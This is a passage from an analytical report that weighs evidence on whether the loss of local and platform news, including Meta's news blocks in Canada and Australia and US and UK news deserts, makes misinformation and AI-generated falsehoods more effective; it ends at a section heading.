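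None of this rules out large effects on a few people. Allcott and colleagues note that a small share of users see significant amounts of false content, and an average across thousands of participants can hide the effects on them. Effects may also differ between countries. *Deactivation Experiment*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes a planned study in which more than 8,000 people across 23 countries would reduce their social media use for two weeks. The study would measure news knowledge, among other outcomes. It could show whether people in poorer or less democratic countries lose more knowledge when they leave social media, but it would still remove true and false content together.

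### Asking people to avoid the news

Someone who stops following the news but stays on social media more closely resembles a person who has lost a trusted source. Ventura and Tucker point out that experiments with a short "news vacation" also left political attitudes unchanged. In the United States, researchers asked 457 of 803 participants to avoid news on all devices for a week. In Poland, they asked 445 of 939 to consume more news than usual for two weeks. Neither change had a detectable effect on how well people answered questions about current events, and the effects on participation and polarisation were mostly close to zero.

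The American experiment tested only a small reduction in news, so it does not establish that losing news altogether would matter little. Participants who cut back still averaged 3.9 visits a day to news websites, a quarter fewer than the 5.2 in the other group. News sites had made up only about 3% of participants' web visits to begin with. The researchers also tested knowledge of real events, not belief in false stories, so the experiment cannot show whether the participants had become easier to deceive.

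A newspaper's closure also affects more people than one participant's week without news. A participant who avoids the news can still hear about the council from neighbours who read the paper. When the paper closes, the neighbours lose it too, and nobody may be left to attend the council meeting and find out what happened. In discussing their own experiment, Allcott and colleagues similarly warn that deactivating many accounts at once could change how people get information and what outlets cover. Experiments on individuals therefore probably underestimate the effect of losing a paper that nobody replaces.

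Unlike most Canadian Facebook users, participants also know what they have given up, so they have more reason to look for information elsewhere. But Canadians have had years to find substitutes, while the experiments lasted weeks. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

### How readers react when they cannot spot AI fakes

The theory section raised the possibility that readers become warier when they know that reliable information is scarce. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) studies what readers do in a related situation, when they learn how hard AI-generated images are to recognise. The researchers worked with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper, which had about 285,000 online subscribers in 2024.

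Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, 17,199 people, 94% of them subscribers, took one of two randomly assigned quizzes. The first showed three pairs of pictures and asked which were AI-generated. The second showed pairs of real pictures and asked in which countries they were taken. People answered 28% of the questions correctly on the AI quiz, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, and 88% on the other quiz.

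The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It also lowered trust in every outlet and platform in the survey, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung, by roughly 0.05 standard deviations each. People who took the other quiz rated the newspaper 2.91 out of 3 on average, and the AI quiz lowered that score by only about 0.02. Instagram scored 0.76 and X scored 0.25.

Readers trusted the newspaper slightly less but used it more. Over the next three days, people who had taken the AI quiz visited its pages 2.5% more often than the others. The extra visits went mainly to political and economic news, and the researchers found no increase for sport. The effect on visits faded within a couple of weeks, but five months later, subscribers in the AI group were about a third less likely to have cancelled. This means that roughly one more subscriber in a hundred stayed.

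Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI makes all sources noisier, but a trustworthy outlet can limit the damage by checking its material. The precision measure from the tax example (one divided by the variance) illustrates the model. Using invented figures, suppose a trusted outlet has a variance of 1 and a weaker site has a variance of 2. AI adds only 0.2 to the trusted outlet's variance but 2 to the weaker site's.

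| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the trusted outlet | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Precision of the weaker site | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Weight a reader of both gives the trusted outlet | 67% | 77% |

The reader has less confidence in the trusted outlet than before, but relies on it more because the alternative has become much worse. If the trusted outlet closes, only the weaker site remains, with a precision of 0.25. People in a news desert who felt the same worry as the German readers would trust the remaining sources less, but would have no better local source to turn to. A news ban falls between keeping the trusted outlet and losing it, because a worried Facebook user in Canada can still go directly to an outlet's website.

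The experiment offers weak evidence that worry about misinformation is not enough on its own to make people visit a newspaper more often. Heavy and light readers of the newspaper became equally concerned about misinformation after the AI quiz. Heavy readers then made about 0.26 more visits a day, on top of an average of 11.5, while light readers' visits hardly changed. People may return only to outlets they already use habitually. However, light readers averaged about 0.35 visits a day, so they may have responded in proportion without the experiment detecting it, since a 2.5% increase would be less than 0.01 visits a day.

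It is also unclear how often the effect could be repeated. In February 2026 the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found that the AI quiz made no detectable difference to their concern or trust. The same team registered a larger trial in *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025). It divided about 150,000 subscribers into three groups. One received an article on how to spot deepfake videos (realistic fakes made with AI), another a different news story, and the third no email. Like the first experiment, the trial was designed to measure demand for the newspaper, in this case through visits and subscriptions, and not whether its readers are harder to deceive.

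### Varying the falsehood and the accurate source together

None of the experiments above measures the interaction effect directly, because none randomly assigns both who sees a falsehood and who has an accurate source to compare it with.

The experiment by Anspach and Carlson comes closest, because it compared Americans who saw misinformation with Americans who did not. It found that misinformation had some of its largest effects on people with low trust in mainstream media. These people are in one respect like people who have lost a trusted source, because they do not believe the accurate reports that exist. The result therefore suggests that misinformation has a larger effect on people who have lost a trusted source.

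But they measured trust instead of randomly assigning it. People who distrust the media may also differ from others in their politics or existing beliefs, and those differences could explain why the falsehoods affected them more. Misinformation also had large effects on people with high information literacy, which is hard to explain by a lack of good sources. Anspach and Carlson argue that it changed the beliefs of people with low information literacy less because they tended to be wrong already.

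Missing news may therefore not always make falsehoods more effective. If most people in a town without a paper already believe that the council has sold the reservoir, a post claiming this cannot mislead many more of them. Missing news would then increase false belief but reduce the additional effect of the post. This is most likely on subjects where people tend to guess wrong. It is less likely for a specific invention, such as a false quotation, which hardly anyone would believe before hearing it.

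Researchers could test this directly with the reservoir claim by randomly assigning people to four groups. One group would read a false AI-written article about the sale, another would read an accurate report from a newspaper they trust, a third would read both, and a fourth would read neither. Everyone would then answer the same question about whether the council had sold the reservoir. Two more groups could read a human-written version of the false article, one with the accurate report and one without, to check whether AI authorship makes a difference.

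Such an experiment needs many participants because it estimates the difference between two differences, each of which is uncertain. With the invented figures from the reservoir table, detecting the 8-point effect of the falsehood where the paper exists would take about 580 people (for an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level). Detecting the 8-point interaction effect would take about 2,800. If the interaction effect were only 2 points, the experiment would need about 43,000 people, more than twice the size of Allcott and colleagues' Facebook sample. A small experiment that found no interaction effect would therefore be weak evidence that none exists.

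Showing people an accurate report also makes the task easier than it is in real life. Readers seldom see an accurate report beside a false story online. They may never look for one, and if they do, what they find depends on whether anyone has covered the subject and how the search engine ranks the results. A more realistic experiment would give people access to a trusted outlet for several months and let them decide whether to use it. Fewer of them would then see the accurate report, so the experiment would need an even larger sample.

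## Platform news bans in Canada and Australia

Meta's news block in Canada is a more realistic test of losing trusted sources than the experiments in the previous section, but its effects are harder to isolate because nobody assigned people to it at random.

### The Online News Act and what Meta blocks

Canada's parliament passed the Online News Act in June 2023. The law requires large platforms to bargain with news organisations and pay them for content that appears on their services. It applied to only two companies, Google and Meta. Google agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year and received an exemption. Meta called the law's premise flawed and instead removed news from Facebook and Instagram by 9 August 2023.

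Meta's block in Canada depends on who publishes a post, not on its subject. People in Canada cannot see posts from Canadian or foreign news publishers and broadcasters, or share links to their articles. Politicians, government departments, commentators and ordinary users can still post about current events, whether or not what they write is true. The block therefore removes the outlets that do most of the checking, but not the people who repeat, distort or invent news stories. A page that fabricates news can stay up as long as Meta does not class it as a news outlet.

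Some real news still gets through. A few outlets escaped the block, and Meta lets some smaller ones post Canadian Press news agency stories every day, according to the media policy blogger howardalaw (2026) in *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act*. Users also get around the block by adding a stray character to a web address and telling readers how to correct it, or by linking to an outlet's post on X. In July 2024, 36% of Canadian Facebook and Instagram users said they had seen news content or links there in the previous six months, according to *Old News, New Reality* (2024) by the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group based at McGill University and the University of Toronto.

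These leaks matter legally because Meta avoids paying by claiming that it no longer carries news. Aengus Bridgman, the Observatory's director, told The Tyee (2024) that this workaround "feels tenuous". By 21 November 2026, Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, had held a case on the question for 290 days without deciding it, howardalaw noted.

Meta's news block was still in place in early December 2026, but it may end soon. According to a Politico report described in a Canadian Press story on CityNews Toronto, Meta and the government came close to a deal before trade talks with the United States collapsed in August. Under the reported deal, Meta would have stopped blocking news, sought commercial agreements with publishers and paid for two jobs at the body that distributes Google's money. In return, it would have been exempt from the Act. The culture minister, Marc Miller, called the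 discussions confidential. On 2 December, Unifor urged him to reject any deal without fair compensation and argued that anything below Google's annual payment would be a step backwards.

Geist (2026), in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*, argues that in the 2026 federal budget the government largely abandoned its strategy of making platforms pay and replaced it with about 1.5 billion dollars of public money for culture and news. That money may keep some outlets open, but it does not put their reporting back on Facebook.

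### What news outlets lost

The Observatory was already collecting Facebook posts when the block began. Bridgman's team tracked 987 pages of Canadian news outlets, 183 pages run by politicians, advocacy groups and commentators, and 589 public groups about politics or a local community. It compared average activity from 1 June to 8 August 2023 with average activity from 9 August to the end of the year.

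The losses in engagement (reactions, comments and shares) given earlier, about 64% for national outlets and 85% for local ones, come from this study. National outlets' posts also fell to 63% of their earlier number, and local outlets' posts to 47%. Almost half of the local outlets had stopped posting on Facebook before the end of September.

The engagement figures probably understate what Canadians lost, because people abroad could still see and react to the pages. Bridgman's team noticed that some outlets that still drew engagement were posting sports and entertainment stories of interest outside Canada. The block ended Canadians' views of news posts on Facebook, which had numbered 5 to 8 million a day, according to Observatory figures in Reuters' *When Facebook blocks news, studies show the political risks that follow* (2024).

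A year later, the Observatory compared 26 May to 19 June 2024 with the same dates in 2023. Canadian outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram combined. Their engagement rose somewhat on TikTok but fell somewhat on YouTube, and their total across five platforms was down 43%. Of the 713 local outlets that had been active on social media, 212, or 30%, no longer posted on any platform. These outlets had not necessarily closed, since they may still have been publishing on their own websites or in print.

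The block did not cause all of these losses. Lavigne and colleagues point out that several of the largest owners of local newspapers were in financial trouble at the time. Facebook was also showing people less news in countries where it did not block it. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) found that reactions to posts by 40 national news organisations in the United States fell by about 78% over that period, while reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as those of restaurants and sports leagues, rose.

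A fall of 78% over three years is about 40% a year. If Canadian outlets had declined at the same rate, they would have kept only 60% of their engagement after a year, even without the block. They kept 15%, so the block would account for a fall of 75% (from 60 to 15), not 85%. This correction is rough, since the American decline was not steady and may not match Canada's. It matters less for the 2023 comparison, whose two periods are centred only three and a half months apart. Over that time, the American trend would have reduced engagement by about 14%.

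Outlets in smaller communities lost the most engagement. Lavigne and colleagues compared engagement across all platforms in the six months before and after the block. It fell by 89% for outlets in rural areas and mid-sized cities, compared with 48% for those in large cities. Rural outlets had few other ways to reach people online. By 2025, only 27% of them were active on X, half the share two years earlier, and fewer than 5% were on YouTube or TikTok.

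If losing trusted sources makes falsehoods more effective, the increase should be largest in small towns. Most Canadians live in larger places, so a national average could hide it. But engagement figures don't measure whether rural Canadians came to believe more false claims than people in Toronto did.

### What Facebook users did instead

Facebook's users barely changed their habits after the ban. The political and community groups had as many posts as before, and each post drew as many reactions. In a smaller sample of 60 groups, the number of different people posting each week also held steady, so the volume of posts was not being kept up by a few members posting more after others left. Engagement with pages run by politicians and commentators did not change on average.

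Jeff Ballingall, who runs the right-wing page Canada Proud, told Reuters that its clicks had surged since the block. The page, which had about 540,000 followers, could have grown while others shrank, and an average across pages would not show this.

Rumour theory predicts that people who run short of authoritative news will turn to one another. Activity in these groups stayed steady, which gives no sign that this happened. One reason may be that people look for substitutes only when they notice a shortage, and in July 2024 only 35% of Facebook and Instagram users knew about the block. Another is that members found ways to keep getting the news.

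Screenshots were the main substitute for links to Canadian news. In the sampled groups, posts with a screenshot of a Canadian news story rose from about 19 a week to 68. Posts with links to Canadian news fell by about 192 a week, so the additional screenshots replaced about a quarter of the lost links. But in political groups, the screenshots drew as much total engagement as the links had before.

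A screenshot is a poor replacement for a link in other ways. Sara Parker, who led the study, told Nieman Lab (*Screenshots are one big winner of Meta's news ban in Canada*) that most screenshots came from the bigger national outlets, and that people often posted just the headline and a key paragraph. Local reporting was therefore less likely to survive in this form. Anyone can also fake a screenshot, and readers cannot click through to the outlet's site to check that it published the story.

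Taylor Owen, who worked on the Observatory's study, told Reuters that memes were replacing news in political groups, while the published version emphasises screenshots of real articles. A screenshot keeps some reliable reporting in people's feeds, which a meme usually does not. Both kinds of image were common. The team used image-recognition software to sort 45,033 pictures from the sampled groups, and it classed about 70% as related to Canadian news or politics but only 21% as showing an article or headline. Other political images outnumbered pictures of news by more than two to one, though the sample also includes the weeks before the block.

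### Did unreliable sources gain?

The best-known evidence that unreliable sources gained from the news block in Canada comes from NewsGuard, a company that scores websites for accuracy. In an analysis for Reuters, it found that these sources received 2.2% of likes, comments and shares in Canada in the 90 days before the block and 6.9% in the 90 days after it. The percentages don't establish that engagement with unreliable sources tripled, because Reuters did not specify the total from which NewsGuard calculated them.

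If the total was all activity on Facebook, and that activity stayed constant, then engagement with unreliable sources roughly tripled. But NewsGuard rates news and information sites, so the total was more likely engagement with the sites it rates. In that case, the block reduced the total by removing most of the engagement with reliable sites.

Call engagement with unreliable sources U and engagement with reliable ones R. The unreliable share is U ÷ (U + R). Out of every 100 interactions before the block, U was 2.2 and R was 97.8. If U stayed at 2.2, the share would reach 6.9% once R had fallen to about 29.7:

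2.2 ÷ (2.2 + 29.7) = 6.9%

A fall from 97.8 to 29.7 is a loss of about 70%, which is between the 64% loss the Observatory measured for national outlets and the 85% loss it measured for local ones. The entire rise in the unreliable share could therefore have happened without any increase in likes or comments on unreliable sources.

The same arithmetic shows how much depends on the exact size of the loss.

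| Fall in engagement with reliable sources | Unreliable share if unreliable engagement stays constant | Change in unreliable engagement needed to produce 6.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 64% (as for national outlets) | 5.9% | up 19% |
| 70% | 6.9% | none |
| 85% (as for local outlets) | 13.0% | down 51% |

It is not even certain whether people engaged with unreliable sources more or less after the block. They engaged somewhat more if NewsGuard's reliable sources lost as much engagement as the national outlets did, but only half as much as before if those reliable sources lost as much as the local outlets did.

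The share still describes a real change in what people encountered. Before the block, there were about 44 interactions with reliable sources for every one with an unreliable source, and afterwards about 13. With a constant volume of falsehoods, that change would increase false belief only if reliable reports counteract false ones. NewsGuard's figures cannot show whether this happens, because they count interactions such as likes, which do not reveal what people believe. Unreliable sites also publish some true stories, so engagement with them is not always engagement with falsehoods.

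The Observatory looked for the same problem but found that the share of links leading to known misinformation sites fell by about half after the block. Bridgman's team counted links in 244 political groups to sites listed by the Global Disinformation Index, an organisation that assesses news sites. Before the block, 5,612 of 198,587 links (2.8%) led to listed sites. Afterwards, 5,306 of 379,202 did (1.4%).

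The raw counts are almost equal, but the second period was about twice as long (145 days against 69).

| Links posted per day in political groups | Before the block | After the block | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| To listed misinformation sites | 81 | 37 | down 55% |
| To all sites | 2,878 | 2,615 | down 9% |

Here the total hardly changed, so the share fell because people posted fewer misinformation links, at least by this measure.

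Both results can be correct. NewsGuard counted reactions to sources, while the Observatory counted links that people posted in groups. A site could receive fewer links in political groups but still get plenty of likes on its own page. The organisations also used different lists of sites and covered different periods.

The reason the misinformation links declined is less clear. Bridgman's team suggests that users who had learned they could not share news may have stopped sharing anything that resembled it, including links to these sites. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (Pehlivan, Park and colleagues, 2025) adds that Facebook's moderation algorithms may have changed. Meta's block might also have caught some of the listed sites. The links could have declined for any of these reasons even if people were as interested in false stories as before.

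People may also have moved false stories into images. Checking links against a list of web addresses cannot detect a false claim in a meme or an AI-generated picture, and political groups were sharing more images as they shared fewer news links. This is a serious gap for studying AI-generated disinformation, because a fabricated quotation on a picture of a politician can spread without a website. The Observatory's finding is therefore good evidence that links to known misinformation sites did not replace the missing news, but weak evidence about false content as a whole.

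### AI-generated posts three years later

The NewsGuard and Observatory figures date from 2023, when AI-generated posts were less common. The Observatory could not easily continue the series because Meta closed CrowdTangle, the tool that supplied the data, in August 2024. Pehlivan and colleagues explain that the replacement runs in a restricted environment incompatible with their system, and that collecting Facebook data in other ways proved too difficult.

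The Observatory's 2026 survey fills part of the gap. A third of social media users saw posts from traditional media often or very often, and respondents saw AI-generated political posts nearly as often. Of those who saw the AI posts, 74% wanted fewer.

The question about AI covered social media in general, including platforms where news remains available. Comparing Facebook users with people who mainly use YouTube or TikTok would be more informative, but the groups also differ in age and interests. Self-reports may also miss many AI posts. The German newspaper readers in the earlier experiment did barely better than guessing at identifying AI-generated pictures, so Canadians have probably seen AI posts without recognizing them, and may have mistaken some real posts for AI.

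The survey therefore suggests that AI content is now a normal part of Canadian feeds, but does not connect its spread to the block.

### Meta's case that Facebook can do without news

Meta argued that the 2024 findings supported its position. A spokesperson told Reuters that the research confirmed that people come to Facebook and Instagram even without news. The spokesperson added that Canadians could still find authoritative information there from a range of sources, and that Meta's fact-checking process was working to stop the spread of misinformation. On this view, other sources and fact-checkers can take the place of news in countering misinformation.

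Some evidence supports Meta's position. Links to listed misinformation sites fell after Meta blocked news. In the 2020 Facebook experiment described earlier, removing reshared posts reduced the political news people saw without detectably changing their beliefs. If news on Facebook has little influence on what people believe, losing it should do little harm.

But people's continued use of Facebook shows only that they did not need news to enjoy it, not that they were as well informed as before. The field experiment in France and Germany suggests that following news does keep people better informed, since those who followed two news accounts became better at telling true stories from false ones. That experiment is more relevant to Meta's claim than the one on reshared posts, because the news accounts were mainstream outlets, while reshared posts include all sorts of material.

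Meta's news block is hardest to defend in emergencies. Wildfires spread in northern Canada soon after the block began, and local outlets that had used Facebook to pass on safety orders could no longer reach people on the platform. Government accounts stayed visible, but Bridgman's team, citing a report in Wired, concluded that they were not enough to counter misinformation and confusion in small, rural communities. This fits Shibutani's theory that error grows when excitement is intense and official channels cannot meet the demand for news. However, the evidence comes from journalists' accounts of particular places. Nobody counted how many people believed a false claim about the fires, or compared them with people in a similar emergency who had news on Facebook.

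Canadians seem to want news organisations when something important happens. Lavigne and colleagues examined 135 major events from 2023 to 2025 on platforms that still carry news. News organisations received 88% of the engagement on TikTok and 68% on YouTube, and political influencers received the rest. On X, however, influencers received 89%. Someone who relies on Facebook during such an event cannot visit a news organisation's page there, and may not know why it is missing.

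Fact-checking does not replace that kind of reporting, because fact-checkers cannot check every rumour about a small town's council. A local newspaper can tell readers what the council decided before anyone invents a different story. Meta's safeguards may also have weakened since it made its argument. Talaga and colleagues note that in January 2025 Meta relaxed its moderation standards and stopped reducing the visibility of political content. In their American data, reactions to news then recovered, especially reactions to low-quality outlets.

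### Australia's eight days without news

Facebook had blocked news once before, as Australia's parliament prepared to pass its own law requiring platforms to bargain with publishers. On 18 February 2021, the company stopped people in Australia from seeing or sharing news. Five days later the government agreed to amend the law, and news pages returned on 26 February.

Facebook's block in Australia also removed posts from many pages that did not belong to news outlets, including those of state health departments, the Bureau of Meteorology, fire and emergency services, and charities. This happened days before the country's first COVID-19 vaccinations. Facebook soon restored many of these pages and described their removal as a mistake, but Australians on Facebook had briefly lost official information as well as journalism. Canada's block left government pages in place.

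The Australian block shows how quickly a platform can remove news sources people rely on. Visits to publishers' websites fell almost immediately. But visits and engagement measure what reached people, and the block lasted only eight days, which is too short to learn much about what they believed.

Suppose that losing news on Facebook steadily raised belief in false claims by 10 percentage points over a year, which would be a very large effect. After eight days, the rise would be only about 0.2 points. A survey of 2,000 people could not detect that change, because its margin of error is about 2 points. In the American experiment described earlier, volunteers who cut back on news for a week showed no detectable change in their knowledge of current events, even though they cut back on every device, not just one platform.

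A sudden emergency could produce a faster effect, because a false evacuation order can mislead people within an hour. But Australian television, radio and newspapers reported the block prominently, so Australians had a better chance than Canadians of noticing the loss and getting news elsewhere. Those who did not use Facebook for news lost little. In 2023, only 32% of Australians used it for news, according to University of Canberra figures that Reuters reported.

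The block also came almost two years before the release of ChatGPT, so most people had no practical way to fill the gap in news with AI-generated articles. Australia could still become a more relevant case. In 2024 Facebook said it would not extend its payment deals with Australian publishers, and Reuters reported that it would probably block news again if the government tried to enforce the law.

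### A comparison group and a measure of belief

Before-and-after figures cannot separate the effect of a block from other changes in the same months. Bridgman's team used the pages of Canadian politicians and commentators as a rough control group, but recognised that the block could have affected those pages too, by sending some frustrated news readers to them and driving others off Facebook. These two effects could have cancelled out. The team proposed adding political groups and commentators from outside Canada to the control group.

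American Facebook users are an obvious comparison group, since they use the same platform and kept their news. The usual method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected one. Talaga and colleagues used it to compare news pages with non-news pages. For example, NewsGuard's unreliable share rose by 4.7 points in Canada. If the US share had risen from 2.2% to 4.0% over the same 180 days (an invented figure), 1.8 points of Canada's rise would probably have happened anyway, leaving 2.9 points attributable to the block. The method works only if the share would have changed by the same amount in both countries without the block, which researchers can partly check by comparing earlier months.

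A comparison group would improve the estimates of exposure and engagement, but to learn what people believed, researchers would need to ask people in both countries about the same false claims. These would include AI-generated claims that had spread in both countries and equally plausible ones that the researchers had invented and nobody had circulated, like the placebo story about Donald Trump's rallies in the Facebook deactivation experiment.

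| People who believe the claim (invented figures) | Claim nobody circulated | Claim that circulated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (news available on Facebook) | 12% | 20% | 8 points |
| Canada (news blocked on Facebook) | 14% | 27% | 13 points |

In this example the interaction effect would be 5 points (13 − 8). The result would be valid only if the circulating claims had reached similar numbers of people in both countries and were equally plausible to both. A false story about the Canadian prime minister would meet neither condition. Stories about celebrities or health would probably work better.

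Nobody ran such a survey before August 2023, so researchers can no longer measure what Canadians believed just before they lost news on Facebook. But if Meta restores news, researchers will have a second natural experiment, this time with AI-generated posts already common. They could survey Canadians and Americans before the change and again some months later to see whether false belief falls more in Canada. The first survey may need to start soon, because Heer reported that Meta's head of public policy in Canada told Politico in early November 2026 that news would "very likely" return through the trade talks.

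## Comparing places with and without local news

Meta blocked news on Facebook across all of Canada, so no part of the country could serve as a comparison. Newspapers, however, close one town or county at a time, which lets researchers compare places that have lost local news with places that still have it. The two groups usually differ in other ways, too.

### How Medill counts news deserts

The number of news desert counties in the United States rose from just over 150 in 2005 to 206 in 2024 and 212 in 2025, according to *The State of Local News 2025* (Metzger, 2025). It then rose by 26 to reach 238 in 2026, according to *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (Medill Local News Initiative, 2026). Medill's researchers counted 170 newspaper closures between July 2025 and August 2026, 30 of them in Illinois. *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (Medill Local News Initiative, 2026) attributes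 the closures partly to costs, as the price of newsprint rose by nearly 18% while many small papers were barely breaking even. A 130-mile stretch across five counties in southern Illinois now has essentially no local journalism.

Medill classes a county as a news desert if it has no professional news source based there. According to Metzger, its database includes newspapers, digital sites, ethnic media and public broadcasters that produce original local news. The researchers leave out aggregators, community message boards and AI-generated content farms, so a county whose only "local" website is an AI content farm is still a desert. The news network Patch runs more than 11,000 local sites, too many to review by hand, so the team wrote a program to collect the ten latest stories from each. A site qualified if at least two of those stories were original reports from the past month, and only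 535 Patch sites did. The 2026 edition added commercial television, but that cannot explain the rise in deserts, because counting another type of outlet can only reduce the number of counties that have none.

Many other places have very little local news. In 2025, 1,525 counties had a single source, usually a weekly newspaper. The Southern Illinoisan still publishes, but it has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. Traffic to local newspapers' websites has fallen by half, according to Editor and Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). Some residents may see as little of a paper that still prints as Canadians see of the local outlets that stopped posting on social media. This makes comparisons harder, because places counted as having local news may have little more of it than the news deserts. A study could find little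 difference between the two even if a well-staffed newspaper would make a large one.

News deserts also tend to be poorer and more rural than the rest of the country. In Metzger's figures, their median household income was $61,595, compared with $77,719 nationally, and 16.4% of their residents lived below the poverty line, compared with 12.5%. Almost 80% of the deserts were predominantly rural. Any of these differences could affect how much misinformation people see, whether or not they have a newspaper.

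### What Americans in news deserts browse

Many journalists and academics have argued that misinformation replaces local news when a local paper closes. *How Americans consume news and bright spots in the local landscape*, from the American Communities Project, notes that researchers have associated the decline of local outlets with misinformation, polarisation and distrust of the media. Greene, Pisharody and colleagues pointed out that nobody had tested the claim on a large scale, and tested it using the browsing records of millions of people in *An evaluation of online information acquisition in US news deserts* (2024).

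The records came from people who used Microsoft's Edge browser on desktop computers in August and September 2021 and had agreed to share diagnostic data. Edge accounts for roughly 10% of desktop browsing in the United States. For each county, the researchers calculated how many of every million page requests went to three kinds of site:

- more than 1,300 low-quality sites, each of which appeared on at least two of four lists by academics and Media Bias/Fact Check
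- nearly 1,300 imitation local news sites, which look like local papers but hide their backers or do no real reporting, and which critics call "pink slime"
- the 25 national news sites with the most traffic.

The study classified any county without a local newspaper as a news desert. Unlike Medill, it did not check for digital sites or broadcasters.

The typical news desert had a lower rate of visits to low-quality sites than the typical county with a newspaper. The median was 721 views per million requests in counties without a newspaper, 1,302 in counties with one and 1,461 in counties with two or more. Of the ten counties with the highest rates, only one had no newspaper.

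The medians do not show that losing a newspaper halves people's exposure to bad sites, because a median does not reflect how high the highest rates are. If three news deserts had rates of 300, 721 and 3,300 (invented figures), their median would be 721 but their average would be 1,440, close to the median for counties with several papers. Small counties can easily have extreme rates because a few heavy users account for much of the browsing there.

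The researchers therefore also compared averages, using three regression models. The first made no adjustments. The second compared deserts with counties that resembled them in features such as population, income, education, broadband access and Republican vote share. The third adjusted for the same features and for differences between states and between days. The table gives the difference between deserts and other counties in views per million requests, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

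| Model | Low-quality sites | National news sites |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustments | −18 (−111 to 75) | +277 (−454 to 1,008) |
| Matched counties | +24 (−112 to 159) | +331 (−337 to 1,000) |
| Adjusted for state and day | −19 (−147 to 110) | +973 (479 to 1,468) |

None of the differences for low-quality sites is statistically significant. The highest value in any of their intervals is 159 extra views per million, about 11% of the median for counties with two or more papers, so a doubling of visits to these sites is very unlikely.

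Imitation local news sites received almost no traffic anywhere. Estimated traffic was slightly lower in news deserts in all three models, but the difference was less than one view per million requests and not statistically significant. If these sites mislead many people in news deserts, they probably reach them in some other way, such as through Facebook posts, where people can read a headline and summary without visiting the site.

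Residents of news deserts may visit national news sites more often, although the difference was significant only in the third model. Greene and colleagues compare its size to the difference between Philadelphia and New York. National news can keep people informed about Congress or vaccines, but national outlets are unlikely to check a rumour that a town council has sold its reservoir. The researchers add that national coverage contains stronger partisan cues, so it may be a poor substitute for a local paper.

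They also looked at how people reached low-quality sites by recording which page each person had visited in the previous 30 seconds. People in news deserts did not reach these sites through search engines or social media more often than people elsewhere. In the unadjusted model, they reached them through social media slightly less often.

Microsoft funded the study and employs two of its authors. It also owns Bing, so it benefits from a finding that search engines do not steer people in news deserts towards bad sites. But the researchers published their method in detail, and the result held under several definitions of a news desert, including counties with at most one paper and counties without a daily.

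Browsing records have more serious limits. They leave out phones, and desktop users tend to be older than the population as a whole. The records include visits to low-quality websites, but not false posts read in a Facebook group. Most of the websites classed as low-quality cover national subjects, so the records would largely miss false stories about a particular town. Greene and colleagues acknowledge that people in news deserts might be worse at recognising falsehoods even if they see no more of them, and that the gap might be wider in an election year.

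The study also ended more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. Operators of imitation local sites already used software to fill in templates, but they could not cheaply produce a convincing article about any town they chose. The results therefore show that news deserts had not filled with low-quality sites by 2021, but they don't cover the period since AI made such sites cheaper to produce.

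### What British researchers found in local groups

The Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, studied social media posts directly and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its report, *No news is bad news* (Gollings and O Regan, 2026), aimed to measure how much false news people share in local online spaces. Tell MAMA, which monitors anti-Muslim hatred in the UK, says the study covered over 125,000 posts from Facebook, X and the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, and found that misinformation was nearly three times as likely in areas with no recognised local media as in areas with strong local media (*New report highlights growing problem of misinformation on social media*).

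Niamh O Regan, one of the two authors, gave a figure of more than 150,000 posts a couple of months earlier in PoliticsHome's *The May elections face a threat from disinformation* (2026), and wrote that the team analysed the posts manually. Human readers can find a false claim in a picture or a comment, which is impossible with a list of web addresses alone. But their judgments could be biased if they know which areas lack a newspaper and expect more misinformation there.

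The comparison is between areas, so its reliability depends mainly on how many areas there were, not on the sample of 125,000 posts. Posts in the same Facebook group come from the same set of members and have the same moderators. If one moderator deletes rumours and another posts them, the difference between their two groups will reflect the moderators more than whether each area has local news, even with thousands of posts from each group.

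The meaning of "three times as likely" also depends on whether the researchers measured the false share of news posts or of all posts. The false share of news posts could triple without anyone posting another falsehood, because a closed newspaper's articles would no longer be in the total. Those missing articles would have less effect on the false share of all posts, which include lost-cat notices and plumber recommendations, so a tripling of that share would be better evidence of more misinformation.

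Poverty or some other difference between the areas could also produce the gap. Suppose that newspapers have no effect at all, but that 6% of posts are false in poor areas and 1% elsewhere. If nine in ten areas without local media are poor, compared with two in ten areas with strong local media, the averages are:

without local media: 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 1% = 5.5%

with strong local media: 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.0%

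In this example, areas without local media would have nearly three times as much misinformation for reasons unrelated to newspapers, but poverty would have to multiply misinformation by six. A single difference such as poverty can produce a threefold gap only if it at least triples misinformation by itself. A modest difference in income is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though several differences together might.

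Immigration and Islamophobia were the most common subjects of the false posts on X and Facebook. A local newspaper can refute a rumour about a hostel in its own town, but it seldom checks a false statistic about national immigration. If most of the posts made national claims, it is also less obvious why the lack of a local paper would triple their number. Perhaps groups in towns without a paper have fewer other things to discuss, or people who have lost local news get more of their information from national influencers.

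The BBC sponsored the research, according to the think tank's launch event page (Social Market Foundation, *Local misinformation*). The report recommends expanding the Local Democracy Reporting Service, a BBC scheme that pays for reporters to cover councils, according to a House of Lords exchange (Hansard, *Misinformation*, 2026). The BBC therefore has an interest in the conclusion that missing local news causes harm. That is a good reason for another team to repeat the comparison, though it doesn't make the finding wrong.

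### How misinformation grew before a by-election

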